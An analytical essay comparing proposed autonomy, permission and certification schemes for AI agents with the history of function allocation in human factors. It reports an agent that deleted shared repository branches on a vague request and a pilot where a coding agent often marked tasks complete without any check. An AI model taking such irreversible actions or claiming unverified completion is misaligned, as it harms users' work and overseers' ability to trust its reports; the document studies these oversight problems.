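# Prospects for formal autonomy schemes for AI agents in light of the human factors record

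## Dividing work between people and machines, and what counts as bypassing a scheme

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a web browser or a company database. An agent acts as well as answers, so it can delete files or spend money by mistake. Developers, researchers and regulators have therefore proposed autonomy schemes, which are formal rules, set before the agent starts work, about what it may do alone, what needs permission and where a person must decide.

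Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, took up a very similar question in 1951. They have since produced many methods for dividing work between people and machines, but designers often didn't use them. People disagree about whether the schemes for agents will fare better, partly because the old methods and the new schemes are less alike than they look.

### Function allocation and the Fitts list

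Function allocation means deciding, during design, which of a system's functions people will perform and which machines will. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (2025), a staff review from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, starts from the questions of whether a system must be completely automatic, for safety for instance, and whether it can be. Designers can seldom answer yes to both, so most systems divide the work between people and machines.

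The best-known guide to that division is the Fitts list. Fitts, Frick and colleagues (1951) drew it up in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* for the Air Navigation Development Board, a US body planning the future of air traffic control. Paul Fitts, a psychologist at Ohio State University, led a group of ten psychologists who spent the summer of 1950 studying the board's plans and visiting control facilities and manufacturers. Their job was to propose a research programme. For that they needed some view of what people would do in a future control system, and the list was their attempt at a general answer. It has 11 statements, six in favour of people and five in favour of machines.

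| People do better at | Machines of 1951 do better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding fast, and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and working flexibly | Holding information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for years and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
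| Inductive reasoning, from many cases to a new principle | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Some entries are based on measurements. For the entry on speed, the group cited flight tests in which experimenters blindfolded and disoriented pilots, then showed them their instruments and asked them to level the aircraft. The pilots took 1.55 seconds on average to begin moving a control, and an autopilot would have reacted much sooner. The entry on judgment has less support. The group called judgment a "nebulous" ability and gave the example of a controller who responds to an unfamiliar emergency by drawing on similar ones.

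A literal reading of the list, that designers should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people, goes well beyond what Fitts and colleagues claimed. They limited the comparison to "present-day machines" and wrote that they could not foresee what engineers would build. They admitted that some of their statements on human performance were little better than informed opinion. They said that cost, training and the upkeep of rarely used skills also matter to the division of work, and they wanted much more specific information before anyone tried to settle the best division. The summary at the front of their report gives machines six strengths because it separates speed from power, which the list combines. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* treats the list as a rule of thumb that never gave designers a systematic way to divide functions in a complex system.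 It also notes that AI now rivals or exceeds people at some tasks that once seemed uniquely human, which weakens the list's claims about what people do better.

The same chapter's discussion of monitoring matters more for AI agents. Fitts and colleagues thought that people monitor automatic machines poorly because they grow bored and inattentive during long stretches of inactivity, and some fall asleep. Someone taking over in an emergency must also already understand the air traffic situation, and a bored monitor may not. The group therefore proposed that machines monitor people instead, with equipment that would make it impossible to break a basic safety rule, such as the rule against assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. They called this a hypothesis that needed testing, and according to their report's foreword, some readers were likely to dispute it. Both ideas have returned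 with AI agents. Users now supervise agents by approving what they propose, and some developers want software to block forbidden actions before they run.

### Levels of automation

The Fitts list gives each function to one side or the other. A scale of levels allows for sharing. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, described ten steps from human to computer control:

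- At step 1 the person makes every decision.
- At steps 2 to 4 the computer works out options and, higher up, recommends one, but the person remains free to ignore it.
- At step 5 the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
- At step 6 the computer announces the action, leaves the person time to stop it, and then acts.
- At steps 7 to 9 the computer acts first. It always reports afterwards at step 7, reports only on request at step 8, and at step 9 reports only if it judges that the person should know.
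- At step 10 the computer also decides whether to do the job at all.

The seemingly small move from step 5 to step 6 changes a lot, because if a person does nothing, the action is stopped at step 5 but goes ahead at step 6.

A single level of automation cannot fully describe a whole system, since a computer may gather information without help and still have no power to act on it. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split a system's work into four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. An air traffic system might collect and sort radar data automatically, recommend a change of course, and leave the controller to give the instruction. They argue that designers need to choose these levels carefully because automation "does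 not merely supplant but changes human activity" and can create new coordination work. They would judge a design first by how it affects the performance of the people in the system.

Scales of this kind spread well beyond the laboratory. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) traces their development from the undersea scale through the four-stage model to the car industry's levels of driving automation, and then to recent scales for AI. Each step on a scale for AI agents is an autonomy level, which is usually defined by what the human still does.

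### Three kinds of scheme applied to one deletion

The three kinds of autonomy scheme for agents are autonomy levels, permission tiers and human checkpoints. A case in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, taken from the company's internal log of agents' misbehaviour, illustrates the differences. Claude Code is the AI company's coding agent.

A user told an agent to "clean up old branches" in a code repository, which stores a project's files and their history. A branch is a separate line of work within the repository. Some branches exist only on one developer's computer, while others are on a shared server, where colleagues may depend on them. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern that matched some of them, and issued a command to delete those. The user may have meant only the local branches, and Anthropic classes the deletion as irreversible.

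Autonomy levels describe the relationship between the user and the agent as a whole. Liu and colleagues adopt a five-step scale from earlier work that names each step after the user's role. Consider an agent asked to delete old branches. If the user is an operator, the agent deletes only what the user tells it to delete. As a collaborator, the user draws up the list of branches with the agent. As a consultant, the user answers the agent's questions, perhaps about how old is old and whether shared branches count. As an approver, the user hears from the agent only in risky situations specified beforehand, so the deletion goes ahead unless shared branches are on that list. As an observer, the user can only watch. Choosing a level therefore does not always settle what happens to the branches, because at the approver step that depends entirely on how well someone wrote the list of risky situations.

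Permission tiers sort actions, whatever the agent's general level of autonomy. The actions in each tier share one rule, such as always allowed, allowed after a check, or forbidden. In Claude Code's auto mode, as Anthropic describes it, the agent can always read and search files. It can also take actions that the user has allowed in advance, with some exceptions for very broad permissions, and edit files inside the project folder, because the user can review those edits later in the project's history. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a classifier, a second AI model that judges each action before it runs. The branch deletion would go to this classifier, which should block it because a vague request does not authorise a mass deletion. The agent would then receive the reason and look for a safer route. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops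 the agent and refers the matter to the user. This is an example of runtime enforcement, in which software outside the agent checks each action against the rules before the action runs. A cruder scheme could also block this deletion with a flat ban on deleting anything from the shared server.

At a human checkpoint, the agent must stop until a person approves, rejects or changes what it proposes. Claude Code's manual mode, for example, requires approval before the agent runs a command or modifies a file. In the branch case, the user would see the delete command and could refuse it or restrict it to local branches. This checkpoint matches step 5 of the undersea scale. It protects the branches only if the user notices that the command reaches the shared server.

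These kinds of scheme overlap in practice. The approver level is made up largely of checkpoints, and a permission tier can consist of the actions that require a checkpoint.

### Five ways to bypass a scheme

A scheme can fail to govern an agent even when nothing is wrong with its rules. People can bypass it in five ways:

- Never adopted: a company connects an agent to its repository, and nobody decides which actions need permission.
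- On paper only: the company's policy requires a person to approve the deletion of shared branches, but the agent's settings contain no such rule.
- Dropped after use: a team reviews every deletion for three months, suspends the practice before a deadline and never resumes it.
- Followed without attention: the prompts appear and users approve them by reflex, which may be common, since users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).
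- Switched off: the user disables the prompts, as happens in the 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions that, by Anthropic's count, start in a mode that bypasses them.

The 97% figure is weaker evidence of inattention than it looks. Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, as Anthropic grants, and an attentive user would approve nearly all of those too. Better evidence would be what users do when a prompt contains something dangerous. The 25% figure is more direct, because starting in the bypass mode switches the prompts off. But it doesn't show how much harm those sessions could have done, since some may have run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps the agent away from anything valuable.

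Counting bypasses is harder when one scheme replaces another. Auto-approve means any setting that lets an agent act without a person approving each action, so it covers both bypass mode and auto mode. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Auto mode keeps the permission tiers but replaces most of the human checkpoints with a classifier. Bypass mode removes both the tiers and the checkpoints, so only its users have switched off the whole scheme.

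### Design methods and operating rules

The Fitts list and a permission prompt both divide work between a person and a machine, but at different stages. The list is a design method that designers apply while they plan a system. If they skip it, the system still gets built and runs, and its users may never learn that the method existed. A permission prompt is an operating rule that users meet every day while the system runs, sometimes hundreds of times. Nobody has to remember to consult it, because the agent waits until someone answers.

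Schemes for agents include both. The framework of Liu and colleagues is a design method. An assessor scores an agent on up to twelve dimensions, including how far its effects could spread and whether anyone can undo its actions. A top score on any one dimension puts the agent in the high-risk tier, for which the framework recommends stricter controls such as third-party validation. An agent that can permanently delete shared branches would belong in that tier. But the agent would work exactly as before if a company left the form blank, or completed it and built none of the controls. Claude Code's prompts, by contrast, come with the product, so even a user who has never thought about autonomy levels sees them.

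People can bypass design methods and operating rules in different ways. A design method mostly fails because nobody adopts it or puts its results into practice. An operating rule that ships inside a product has already been adopted and implemented, but people may stop reading its prompts or turn them off. Either can be abandoned after a period of real use.

This limits what the older record can show about agents. If engineers neglected function allocation methods for decades, people may also neglect a new classification form for AI agents. That history is much weaker evidence that a programmer will ignore a prompt that blocks the next command. The closer precedent for the prompt is the doubt, raised in the other half of the 1951 report, that people can stay alert while monitoring a machine that is usually right.

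## What the proposed schemes for AI agents specify

Most published schemes for agents are design methods. Someone chooses an autonomy level before the agent starts work, and product features, staff or separate software must then keep the agent at that level. A 2025 scale that several later proposals build on gave developers terms for describing autonomy but no rule for choosing a level. Proposals from 2026 add rules about who sets the level, what evidence justifies a higher one and when the agent loses it.

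### Levels named after the user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, devised the five user roles in the branch-deletion example: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The user can be a person or another AI agent.

To show that an agent's level of autonomy is a choice, "Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" keeps the model, tools and computer the same and varies only the user's role. In its example, the user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. A collaborator can edit the agent's research plan and take over any part of the work. A consultant can comment on the plan and drafts but may be unable to take over. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency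 stop.

Each level also requires the product to have certain controls, and checking for them is the easiest way to place an existing agent on the scale.

| Level | Controls the product must have | Example systems, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Planning by the user; the agent acts only on request or after approval | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
| 2. Collaborator | Handover of control in both directions; a shared view of progress | OpenAI's Operator |
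| 3. Consultant | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond a yes or no | Gemini Deep Research, GitHub Copilot's agent |
| 4. Approver | Approval of consequential actions; conditions for asking that the user can set | Devin, Manus |
| 5. Observer | An emergency off switch | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from an agent's capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a weak agent can run alone on a simple, well-defined task. The level of autonomy doesn't measure risk, though. They point out that an agent that can earn money after one easy approval is about as risky as one that earns it unaided.

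To use the scheme, a developer picks a role and builds the matching controls, which requires no data. But the scheme has no rule for picking the role, and Feng and colleagues report no organisation that has used it to make that choice. They also leave open how to stop approvers from accepting every request without checking it, and how an agent can recognise a consequential action that nobody listed beforehand.

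### Certificates and the test behind them

Feng and colleagues propose using the levels in autonomy certificates, digital documents that state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of prompts and tools, and working environment. A third party would issue the certificates. Feng and colleagues suggest a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as the evaluation group METR, or a company.

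The developer would give the certifier a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an evidence-based argument that the agent behaves at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. The certifier would run private tests and then either issue the certificate or ask for changes. The certificate would be included in the agent's metadata, so that other developers and agents could read it. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to reapply, though minor updates might be processed faster.

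To find an agent's level, they propose an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches the pass mark on all the main ones, it counts as level 5. If it fails, a standby user starts approving or rejecting its actions, as at level 4. If that isn't enough, the user also gives advice, as at level 3, and so on downwards. The least help the agent needs to pass determines its level. Placing an agent at level 1 would take five rounds, so they suggest starting at the level the tester expects.

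This test measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, which fits poorly with the claim that autonomy is separate from capability. A weak agent that acts without asking anyone and often gets things wrong would pass only with help, so it would receive a low level, although its unsupervised behaviour is exactly what a certificate should limit. A certifier would also need to test whether the agent stops and asks when it should. The autonomy case could include such a test, but Feng and colleagues don't specify one. They report no trial of the certificates, and they leave the tasks and the pass mark to the certifier.

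### Who authorises an action and what it can reach

Feng and colleagues separate an agent's autonomy from its agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it, because the level of autonomy doesn't show how much damage the agent could do. Agency depends heavily on the agent's tools. An agent that runs all day without supervision but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. Giving it many tools and having it keep asking for feedback would increase its agency and reduce its autonomy.

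Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, turn agency into a scale of its own. They work at fortiss, a Bavarian state research institute, and write for regulated settings such as public administration. Their five levels of agency are cumulative:

1. The agent reasons only about material it receives.
2. It uses safe local tools, such as a form checker, with no access to outside systems.
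3. It can read outside sources but change nothing.
4. It can make outside changes that are cheap to undo, such as drafts and pending records.
5. It can make outside changes that are costly to undo, such as final submissions and payments.

On this account, autonomy is about who authorises an action, while agency is about what the action can affect and whether anyone can undo it. For example, a manager's approval doesn't make a payment easier to recover.

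An agent with more autonomy should have less reach, because people have fewer chances to catch its mistakes. Safin and Balta think an agent that scans new legislation and posts briefings can run almost alone, because it can't alter any official record. An agent that updates official records can also be acceptable if a person triggers every step.

They describe six ways to move a system along these scales. Three concern autonomy:

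- A checkpoint always pauses at the same step.
- Escalation lets the agent itself stop when it is unsure.
- Delegation to a second agent removes a person from a sub-task, which raises autonomy.

The other three concern agency:

- Designers can add or remove tools.
- They can "fence" a tool so that it rejects calls outside set bounds, whatever the model attempts.
- They can stage a change as a draft that takes effect only when someone commits it, which brings a level 5 action down to level 4.

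One of Safin and Balta's two worked examples is a system that sorts incoming documents for a public-sector organisation and emails them to the responsible unit. The designers planned a checkpoint where an expert would approve each email. As accuracy improved, they left the checkpoint out of the production version, and the system now refers a document to an expert only when the classifier's confidence falls below a threshold. The change looks reasoned, but Safin and Balta give neither the threshold nor the error rates before and after, so an outsider can't tell whether it was safe.

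Adopters of this scheme must judge how hard each tool's actions would be to undo and decide which combinations of autonomy and agency to accept. Safin and Balta draw curves of equally acceptable combinations, but describe them as qualitative aids that need empirical work before anyone can apply them to a specific system.

### Setting the level by what an organisation will answer for

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure for choosing an agent's autonomy level, written for the oil company ExxonMobil, where they work. Just as an employee may be able to do a task but still need permission, an agent gets one rating for what it can do (C1 to C5) and another for what the organisation allows it to do (A1 to A5). They say the allowed level should never exceed the accountability that the organisation is prepared to accept.

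- A1, "hands on": the agent performs a bounded task when a person calls it.
- A2, "instructions on": the agent recommends, and people carry out every action.
- A3, "eyes on": the agent carries out multi-step work under supervision. Each action needs human approval, or must be reversible, or must come with some means of limiting the harm.
- A4, "mind on": people set the goal and the constraints but don't approve steps, and some actions may be irreversible.
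- A5, "mind off": the organisation sets policies, and the agent makes and executes decisions within them.

Reviewers first rate the agent's capability, which caps the autonomy level it is allowed. A C3 agent, for example, which can plan and use tools to complete tasks that people define, can go no higher than A3. If the risk at that level is unacceptable, the reviewers choose a lower one. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the application needs a redesign.

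Zheng and colleagues report two deployed systems. One finds and repairs gaps in sensor data from drilling. They rate it C4 but run it at A3, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt data further along. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could work at A3 but only gives advice, at A2, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well.

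This is the most direct evidence in the 2026 proposals that a company can use a scheme to hold agents below their technical limits. It doesn't show that the restrictions prevented any harm, since Zheng and colleagues give no incident figures. They also don't report whether different reviewers would reach the same rating, which they leave to future work.

The procedure also depends on a company's existing system for reviewing AI projects. ExxonMobil had already had an intake process, risk questionnaires, trained advisers and a tracking dashboard for two years. The framework leaves the decisive question, whether the risk is acceptable, to that system. A company without one would have to build it. Its reviewers would also have to judge what counts as reversible, which Zheng and colleagues say varies greatly between applications. They consider a change to source code reversible, because the project's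 history keeps the old version, but not a command sent to a chemical plant.

### Raising and lowering the level

That framework allows an organisation to move an agent between A2 and A3 but provides no fixed test for doing so. Three other proposals from 2026 are attempts to supply one. They rely on different evidence: corrections by people, records of checks on the agent's work, and the agent's test conditions.

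Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, treat an agent like a trainee who earns independence one skill at a time. For each skill it first only observes, then produces drafts in isolation (L0), then produces work that takes effect once a person approves it (L1), and finally acts alone under monitoring (L2). Moving from observation to L0 needs only a person's authorisation. Later promotions depend on the correction rate, which is the share of outputs in a batch that a person had to correct. The agent moves up only if:

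- the correction rate is lower than it was three batches earlier;
- the rate is at or below a set ceiling;
- enough outputs pass a quality threshold, where the organisation has a validated way to score quality;
- a person authorises the promotion and the system records it.

Suppose staff corrected 10 of 50 outputs three batches ago and 2 of 50 in the latest batch. The correction rate has fallen from 20% to 4%, so the agent meets the first two conditions if the ceiling is 5%. Taken literally, however, the first condition blocks an agent that makes no mistakes, because a rate of zero cannot fall, so an adopter would need to amend that condition.

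The system lowers the agent's level without a human decision when the correction rate passes a limit, or when the agent's inputs look too different from those it has handled before. To regain the level, the agent must meet every condition again and a person must authorise it again.

The weak point is the correction rate. As Weber and Taneja acknowledge, a low rate may mean that the agent is good or that the reviewer has stopped checking. They recommend occasionally planting test items to see whether reviewers are paying attention. The difficulty probably grows after promotion to L2, where people step in only for exceptions and so make few corrections that could trigger a demotion. Demotions would then have to depend mostly on automatic monitoring.

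The experiment doesn't test any of this, and no agent in it gained or lost a level. It used 40 to 60 prompts per condition, with one AI model grading another's answers. The average score was 0.957 out of 1 on familiar topics and 0.930 on new ones, and a different way of generating answers brought it back to 0.957. An adopter would have to choose the batch size and every threshold, and have reviewers record corrections for as long as the agent runs.

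In *Soei*, Intel engineers Khan and Kumar K S (2026) design a tamper-evident log of what a coding agent did, and they base the agent's promotion on evidence about the work itself. They distinguish the agent's claim that a task is finished from proof, meaning an independent check that ran after the last edit. The agent must pass an evidence gate to reach each level.

| Level | What the agent may do | Main evidence required |
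|---|---|---|
| L0 | Suggest code | None |
| L1 | Edit files, with human approval | A log that separates successful edits from failed ones; a report to the user of how much work is unchecked |
| L2 | Edit and hand back work without approval of each step | Proof or a warning flag for every claim of completion; unchecked work below a target; no leaked passwords or keys |
| L3 | Run several agents that build on each other's work | Exact file versions traced through every handover; proof for at least 95% of completion claims on a reference set of tasks |
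| L4 | Merge and deploy code within a policy | A signed record of where each product came from; tests that confirm completion; a log that can be replayed; automatic loss of the level if results worsen |

An agent earns an autonomy level only for one class of task. It loses the level automatically if a measure crosses its threshold, as might happen after an upgrade to a new model.

In a pilot on 45 real coding sessions, Khan and Kumar K S estimated that 23.4% of the episodes in which an agent edited code ended without any check after the last edit, with a 95% confidence interval from 17.1% to 35.7%. Of 322 to-do items that the agent marked complete after editing, only 136, or 42%, had a check between the edit and the marking, far below the 95% they propose for L3. The 42% may overstate how well the agent verified its work, because the prototype records that a check ran but not whether the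 code passed. The prototype also misses any testing that the developer did by hand outside the agent, so some items counted as unchecked may have been tested. All the sessions came from one developer using one product, so the figures are weak evidence about agents in general.

Most of the scheme does not exist yet. The reference tasks and the software that would enforce the gates are still only planned, and the roadmap by Khan and Kumar K S lists only L1 as available now. An adopter would have to supply full logs and a set of tasks with known correct results, and retest whenever the model changes.

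An agent can also become unfit for its level when nothing about it has changed. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, uses the example of a trading agent that someone tested in calm markets. If markets turn chaotic, the test results are still genuine but no longer apply. In the notation of the paper, a piece of evidence *e* counts at time *t* only if

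Valid(*e*, *t*) and Applicable(*e*, *X*ₜ),

where *X*ₜ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. The evidence that passes this test supports claims, for instance that the agent can trade safely alone. A policy then turns those claims into a level of authority, which can never exceed a ceiling that the agent's owner has declared.

The level of autonomy is one part of that authority, alongside limits on value, permitted actions, environments and approvals. Shajari defines five levels for the trading case and does not present them as universal:

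- A0: the agent only observes.
- A1: it analyses and proposes but cannot carry out consequential actions.
- A2: it carries out a consequential action only after a person approves it.
- A3: it acts alone within set bounds.
- A4: it can also delegate limited authority to other agents.

In one test, the agent moved from a normal market to an unfamiliar one. It dropped from A3 to A1, its maximum order fell from $10,000 to $1,000, and it lost permission to trade with real money. It regained its authority when normal conditions returned. In another test, two policies received identical evidence after the same change. The cautious policy put the agent at A1 with no live trading, while the more tolerant one kept it at A3 with live orders of up to $5,000. The level therefore depends heavily on the owner's tolerance for risk as well as the evidence.

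Another test covered orders that the system had approved before a demotion but not yet sent. The software stamps each approval with a version number that goes up whenever the agent's authority changes. In the test, it refused an order with an old number before the order reached the broker.

The broker was simulated, and Shajari reports no live deployment. The tests show that the prototype follows its rules, but they don't show whether those rules would prevent losses. This scheme gives an adopter the most to maintain: the ceiling, the policy, monitors for changing conditions, and a map of what each piece of evidence depends on. If the map leaves out a dependency, the system won't react when that condition changes.

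### One refund agent on three scales

An online shop's agent might pay refunds of up to $200 by itself and send larger ones to an employee for approval. A refund is a payment, so it is at the top of Safin and Balta's agency scale, among actions that are hard to undo.

The shop must decide who the user is before it can apply the roles that Feng and colleagues describe. They define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which could mean the customer. The scale helps with supervision only if the shop treats its employee as the user. In that case the employee is an approver and the agent is at level 4, because the agent contacts the employee only about large refunds.

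Under the allowed levels of Zheng and colleagues, the large refunds fit A3 because an employee approves them. The small ones go out without approval and are hard to reverse, so they fit A3 only if the shop adds a safeguard, such as a 24-hour hold during which staff can cancel the refund. Otherwise the agent is at A4. The framework doesn't specify how strong a safeguard must be, so two reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether a daily spending cap is enough.

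On Shajari's scale, the agent is at A3 because it acts alone within a bound. The $200 limit is a separate approval rule, similar to the one in his example of a trading agent that needs approval only for orders above $20,000. If the shop's evidence stopped applying, perhaps because of a new kind of fraud, a cautious policy could lower the agent to A1, where it would prepare refunds for employees to pay.

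| Scale | Level of this agent | What happens to a $150 refund at "level 3" |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 4 | The agent consults an employee about preferences, such as leniency over late returns, and asks for sign-off if the payment counts as consequential |
| Zheng and colleagues | A3 with a safeguard, otherwise A4 | An employee approves it, or the shop can reverse it or limit the harm |
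| Shajari | A3, with approval above $200 | The agent pays it alone |

Level 3 also has different meanings in other scales. In *ARYA* (2026), a design for an AI system with six autonomy levels, A3 means that the system acts only after a person approves, so the $150 refund would wait. In *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, Reavis (2026) sketches six levels for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that he heads, and presents them for discussion, not as a finished proposal. He places approval of every action at level 1. At his level 3, an agent acts alone within boundaries. In one of his examples, it approves expenses up to $1,000 and refers larger ones to a person.

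Role names are no more reliable than level numbers for comparing schemes. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures, sets the scale of Feng and colleagues, which names the user's role, beside an older one that names the AI's. At level 2, the AI is a consultant on the older scale, and the user is a collaborator on the newer one. At level 3, the AI is a collaborator and the user is a consultant. Even Safin and Balta, who adapt the levels of Feng and colleagues directly, let the observer at level 5 intervene, while the original observer can only switch the agent off.

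These differences matter when someone uses a level from one scheme in another. Liu and colleagues use the levels of Feng and colleagues as one input to their risk tiers, treating levels 1 and 2 as low risk, 3 and 4 as medium, and 5 as high. At level 2 on Reavis's scale, a person approves a plan and the agent then carries out dozens of steps alone. An assessor who entered that 2 in Liu and colleagues' form would record low risk for an agent that probably belongs at level 3 or 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale. A contract that limits the refund agent to "level 3" should therefore name the scale, and writing out the $200 rule would be safer still.

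## The case that the schemes will be neglected, as function allocation methods were

The proposals for AI agents are too new for anyone to know whether organisations will follow them. Function allocation methods have a history of several decades, and a pessimist can argue from it as follows:

1. Designers seldom used formal allocation methods as written.
2. They had identifiable reasons for not using them.
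3. Those reasons also apply to autonomy schemes for AI agents.
4. Developers and organisations will therefore probably neglect the schemes too.

Good evidence supports the first premise, at least for military and aerospace projects up to the 1990s. The evidence for the second is weaker, because several of the explanations come from people who were proposing their own methods. The third is true of some schemes for agents and largely false of others.

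### One method, question by question

The procedure in *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions* (Pulliam, Price and colleagues, 1983) shows how much work formal allocation involved. A design team takes the plant's control functions one at a time and decides whether an operator, automatic equipment or a combination of the two should perform each.

Consider a burst tube in a steam generator, an example from *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*. In this vessel, hot water from the reactor flows through tubes and boils the water around them. After a burst, the reactor has to shut down, someone or something has to close off the damaged generator, and the core still needs cooling. For each of these functions, the team would ask the following questions in order:

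1. Is automation mandatory, for example because a regulation requires it or because people can't react fast enough?
2. If so, is automation feasible?
3. Is human action mandatory, for example because someone must devise a strategy or weigh values?
4. If so, can a person do it?
5. Is the function too broad to allocate, so that the team must split it first?
6. Is automation technically preferable?
7. Is human control technically preferable?
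8. Should automation take some segments of the work and a person the rest?
9. Should a person have some tasks just to stay occupied, interested or informed?
10. Does the function need splitting after all?
11. If nothing so far has forced a decision, which option is cheaper, or which does the designer prefer?

At the first question, a team would probably give the shutdown to automatic equipment and keep the operator as a backup, because an operator might be too slow. Closing off the damaged generator means operating several valves and pumps in quick succession, following a written procedure, and neither automation nor human action is clearly mandatory. Question 6 favours automation because the steps are routine, but question 9 may return some of them to the operator, who needs to know the state of the plant. Cooling fits the method badly. If water circulates over the fuel naturally, neither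 a person nor a control system has to act, and the regulator's staff argue that traditional methods don't deal well with such features.

At this point the division of work is only a hypothesis, and the team tests it in six ways. Two of the tests are whether a person can meet the demands of the function, first as a component of the system and then as a human being with ordinary limits. The team also checks the cost, the training and procedures, whether the operator will have enough information to follow what the plant is doing, and finally whether the job is satisfying. A function that fails any test goes back for redesign.

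The full method takes a lot of effort. It has 26 steps, and the allocation step expands into 19 smaller ones. The team needs engineers, human factors specialists and normally an experienced engineering psychologist as its chair, and it must document its decisions. Even then, Pulliam and colleagues regarded expert judgment as the only feasible way to make each allocation, because there were no reliable tools for predicting how people would perform.

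### How often designers followed such methods

The most direct evidence of neglect comes from BioTechnology, Inc., the company that developed the nuclear method. In 1979 and 1980 it examined the research literature and the histories of recent procurements for the US Department of Defense, whose regulations required function allocation as a step in design. Price and Pulliam report in *The Allocation of Functions in Man-Machine Systems* that the company "could not find a single case" in which designers had decided the allocation systematically for a whole system.

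That finding is striking, though the standard was strict. A project that used a method only for the cockpit would have counted as a failure. The search could also have missed work that nobody wrote up, and the company had an interest in the result because it later recommended and then developed a new method. Pulliam and colleagues describe the same study in their nuclear report, so the two accounts are one piece of evidence. They add some outside support by reporting that a NASA workshop in 1982 also found no systematic, widely applied way to divide functions between automated systems and pilots.

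From 1988 to 1991, a NATO study group reviewed the human engineering techniques in use in different nations. Beevis and Essens (1997) report in *The NATO Defence Research Group Workshop on Function Allocation* that the group found function allocation to be the weakest class of technique available. Design projects relied on allocation techniques that were narrow and not very detailed, while the ones that human factors researchers recommended were hardly more developed than they had been twenty years earlier.

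The group then organised a workshop on improving them. Participants agreed that function allocation was a necessary part of design, but they presented only applications of existing approaches and improvements to them. The workshop concluded that the approach had "not changed significantly in three decades". These findings are mainly about the methods' quality. They help to explain why designers might have ignored the methods, but a weak technique can still be popular, so the NATO work gives little idea of how many did.

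Older and colleagues came closer to measuring use in 1997, when they compared published methods with what designers of naval systems did in practice. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reports their finding that practitioners still used the Fitts list or a variant of it more than any other technique. Many designers were therefore still allocating functions, but with a rule of thumb from 1951 rather than the elaborate methods.

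Robert Fuld complained in 1993, from his experience as a designer, that major textbooks still championed formal function allocation even though it was a problematic and frustrating way to do practical design. Hancock and Scallen (1996), who summarise his complaint in *The Future of Function Allocation*, were worried that nobody had answered him. If silence means acceptance, they wrote, the field seemed to agree that function allocation had failed. Silence is poor evidence of agreement, since people may not have thought the article worth a reply. Still, if there had been many successful applications, someone would probably have pointed to one.

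Most of the evidence from later years concerns how many methods researchers published. The regulator's staff screened 8,729 sources and kept 123, nearly all from after 1983. More than 39% of these described purely qualitative methods and nearly 25% quantitative ones, with mixed methods in between. Levels of automation came up in 112 sources, and 111 discussed how to keep people in the loop, meaning aware of what the system is doing and able to step in. The number of publications per year has generally risen.

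The review doesn't count real projects that used a method, so designers could have ignored every one of those publications. According to the review, such projects would most likely appear in technical reports from manufacturers and government agencies, which are hard to obtain. The main technical basis for the regulator's 2012 guidance on reviewing function allocation is a literature review from the early 1980s, which suggests that practice moves slowly. But neglect was not universal, because the regulator does review how applicants for nuclear plants have allocated functions.

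The first premise therefore needs a small correction. Designers seldom carried out the full methods, but they did use the simplest one.

### Why designers left the full methods alone

Many of the methods needed data that nobody had. Pulliam and colleagues looked at several computer simulations and procedural guides from the 1960s and 1970s. Most either had never reached a usable form or assumed large collections of human performance data that did not yet exist. Later methods had similar trouble. De Winter and Dodou cite a 2008 model by Wu and colleagues that determines when a car should show messages to its driver. It estimates workload from the driver's age, the car's speed and the curvature of the road. De Winter and Dodou question whether such calculations hold outside the laboratory, the only place where researchers have evaluated many of the newer methods.

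A second explanation is that engineers had usually made the important decisions already. Pulliam and colleagues describe a constant tendency to automate as much as affordable technology allows, without asking whether a function should be automatic. Engineers base these choices on the equipment and build them into hardware and software, which limits what people can do later. Even in the 1983 method, engineers propose a technical solution at step 9 and work out its control requirements at step 10, before the team divides the work between people and machines at step 11. The team can ask the engineers to reconsider, but they would then have to change a design they have already chosen.

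The results were also hard to use. Beevis and Essens note that most techniques made only ordinal comparisons, such as "man is better at" one thing and machines at another. As a result, few analyses could be related directly to system performance. A project manager who learns that people are better at judgment can't work out from that alone how many accidents an operator would prevent by keeping a certain decision, or whether preventing them justifies the cost of training and paying the operator.

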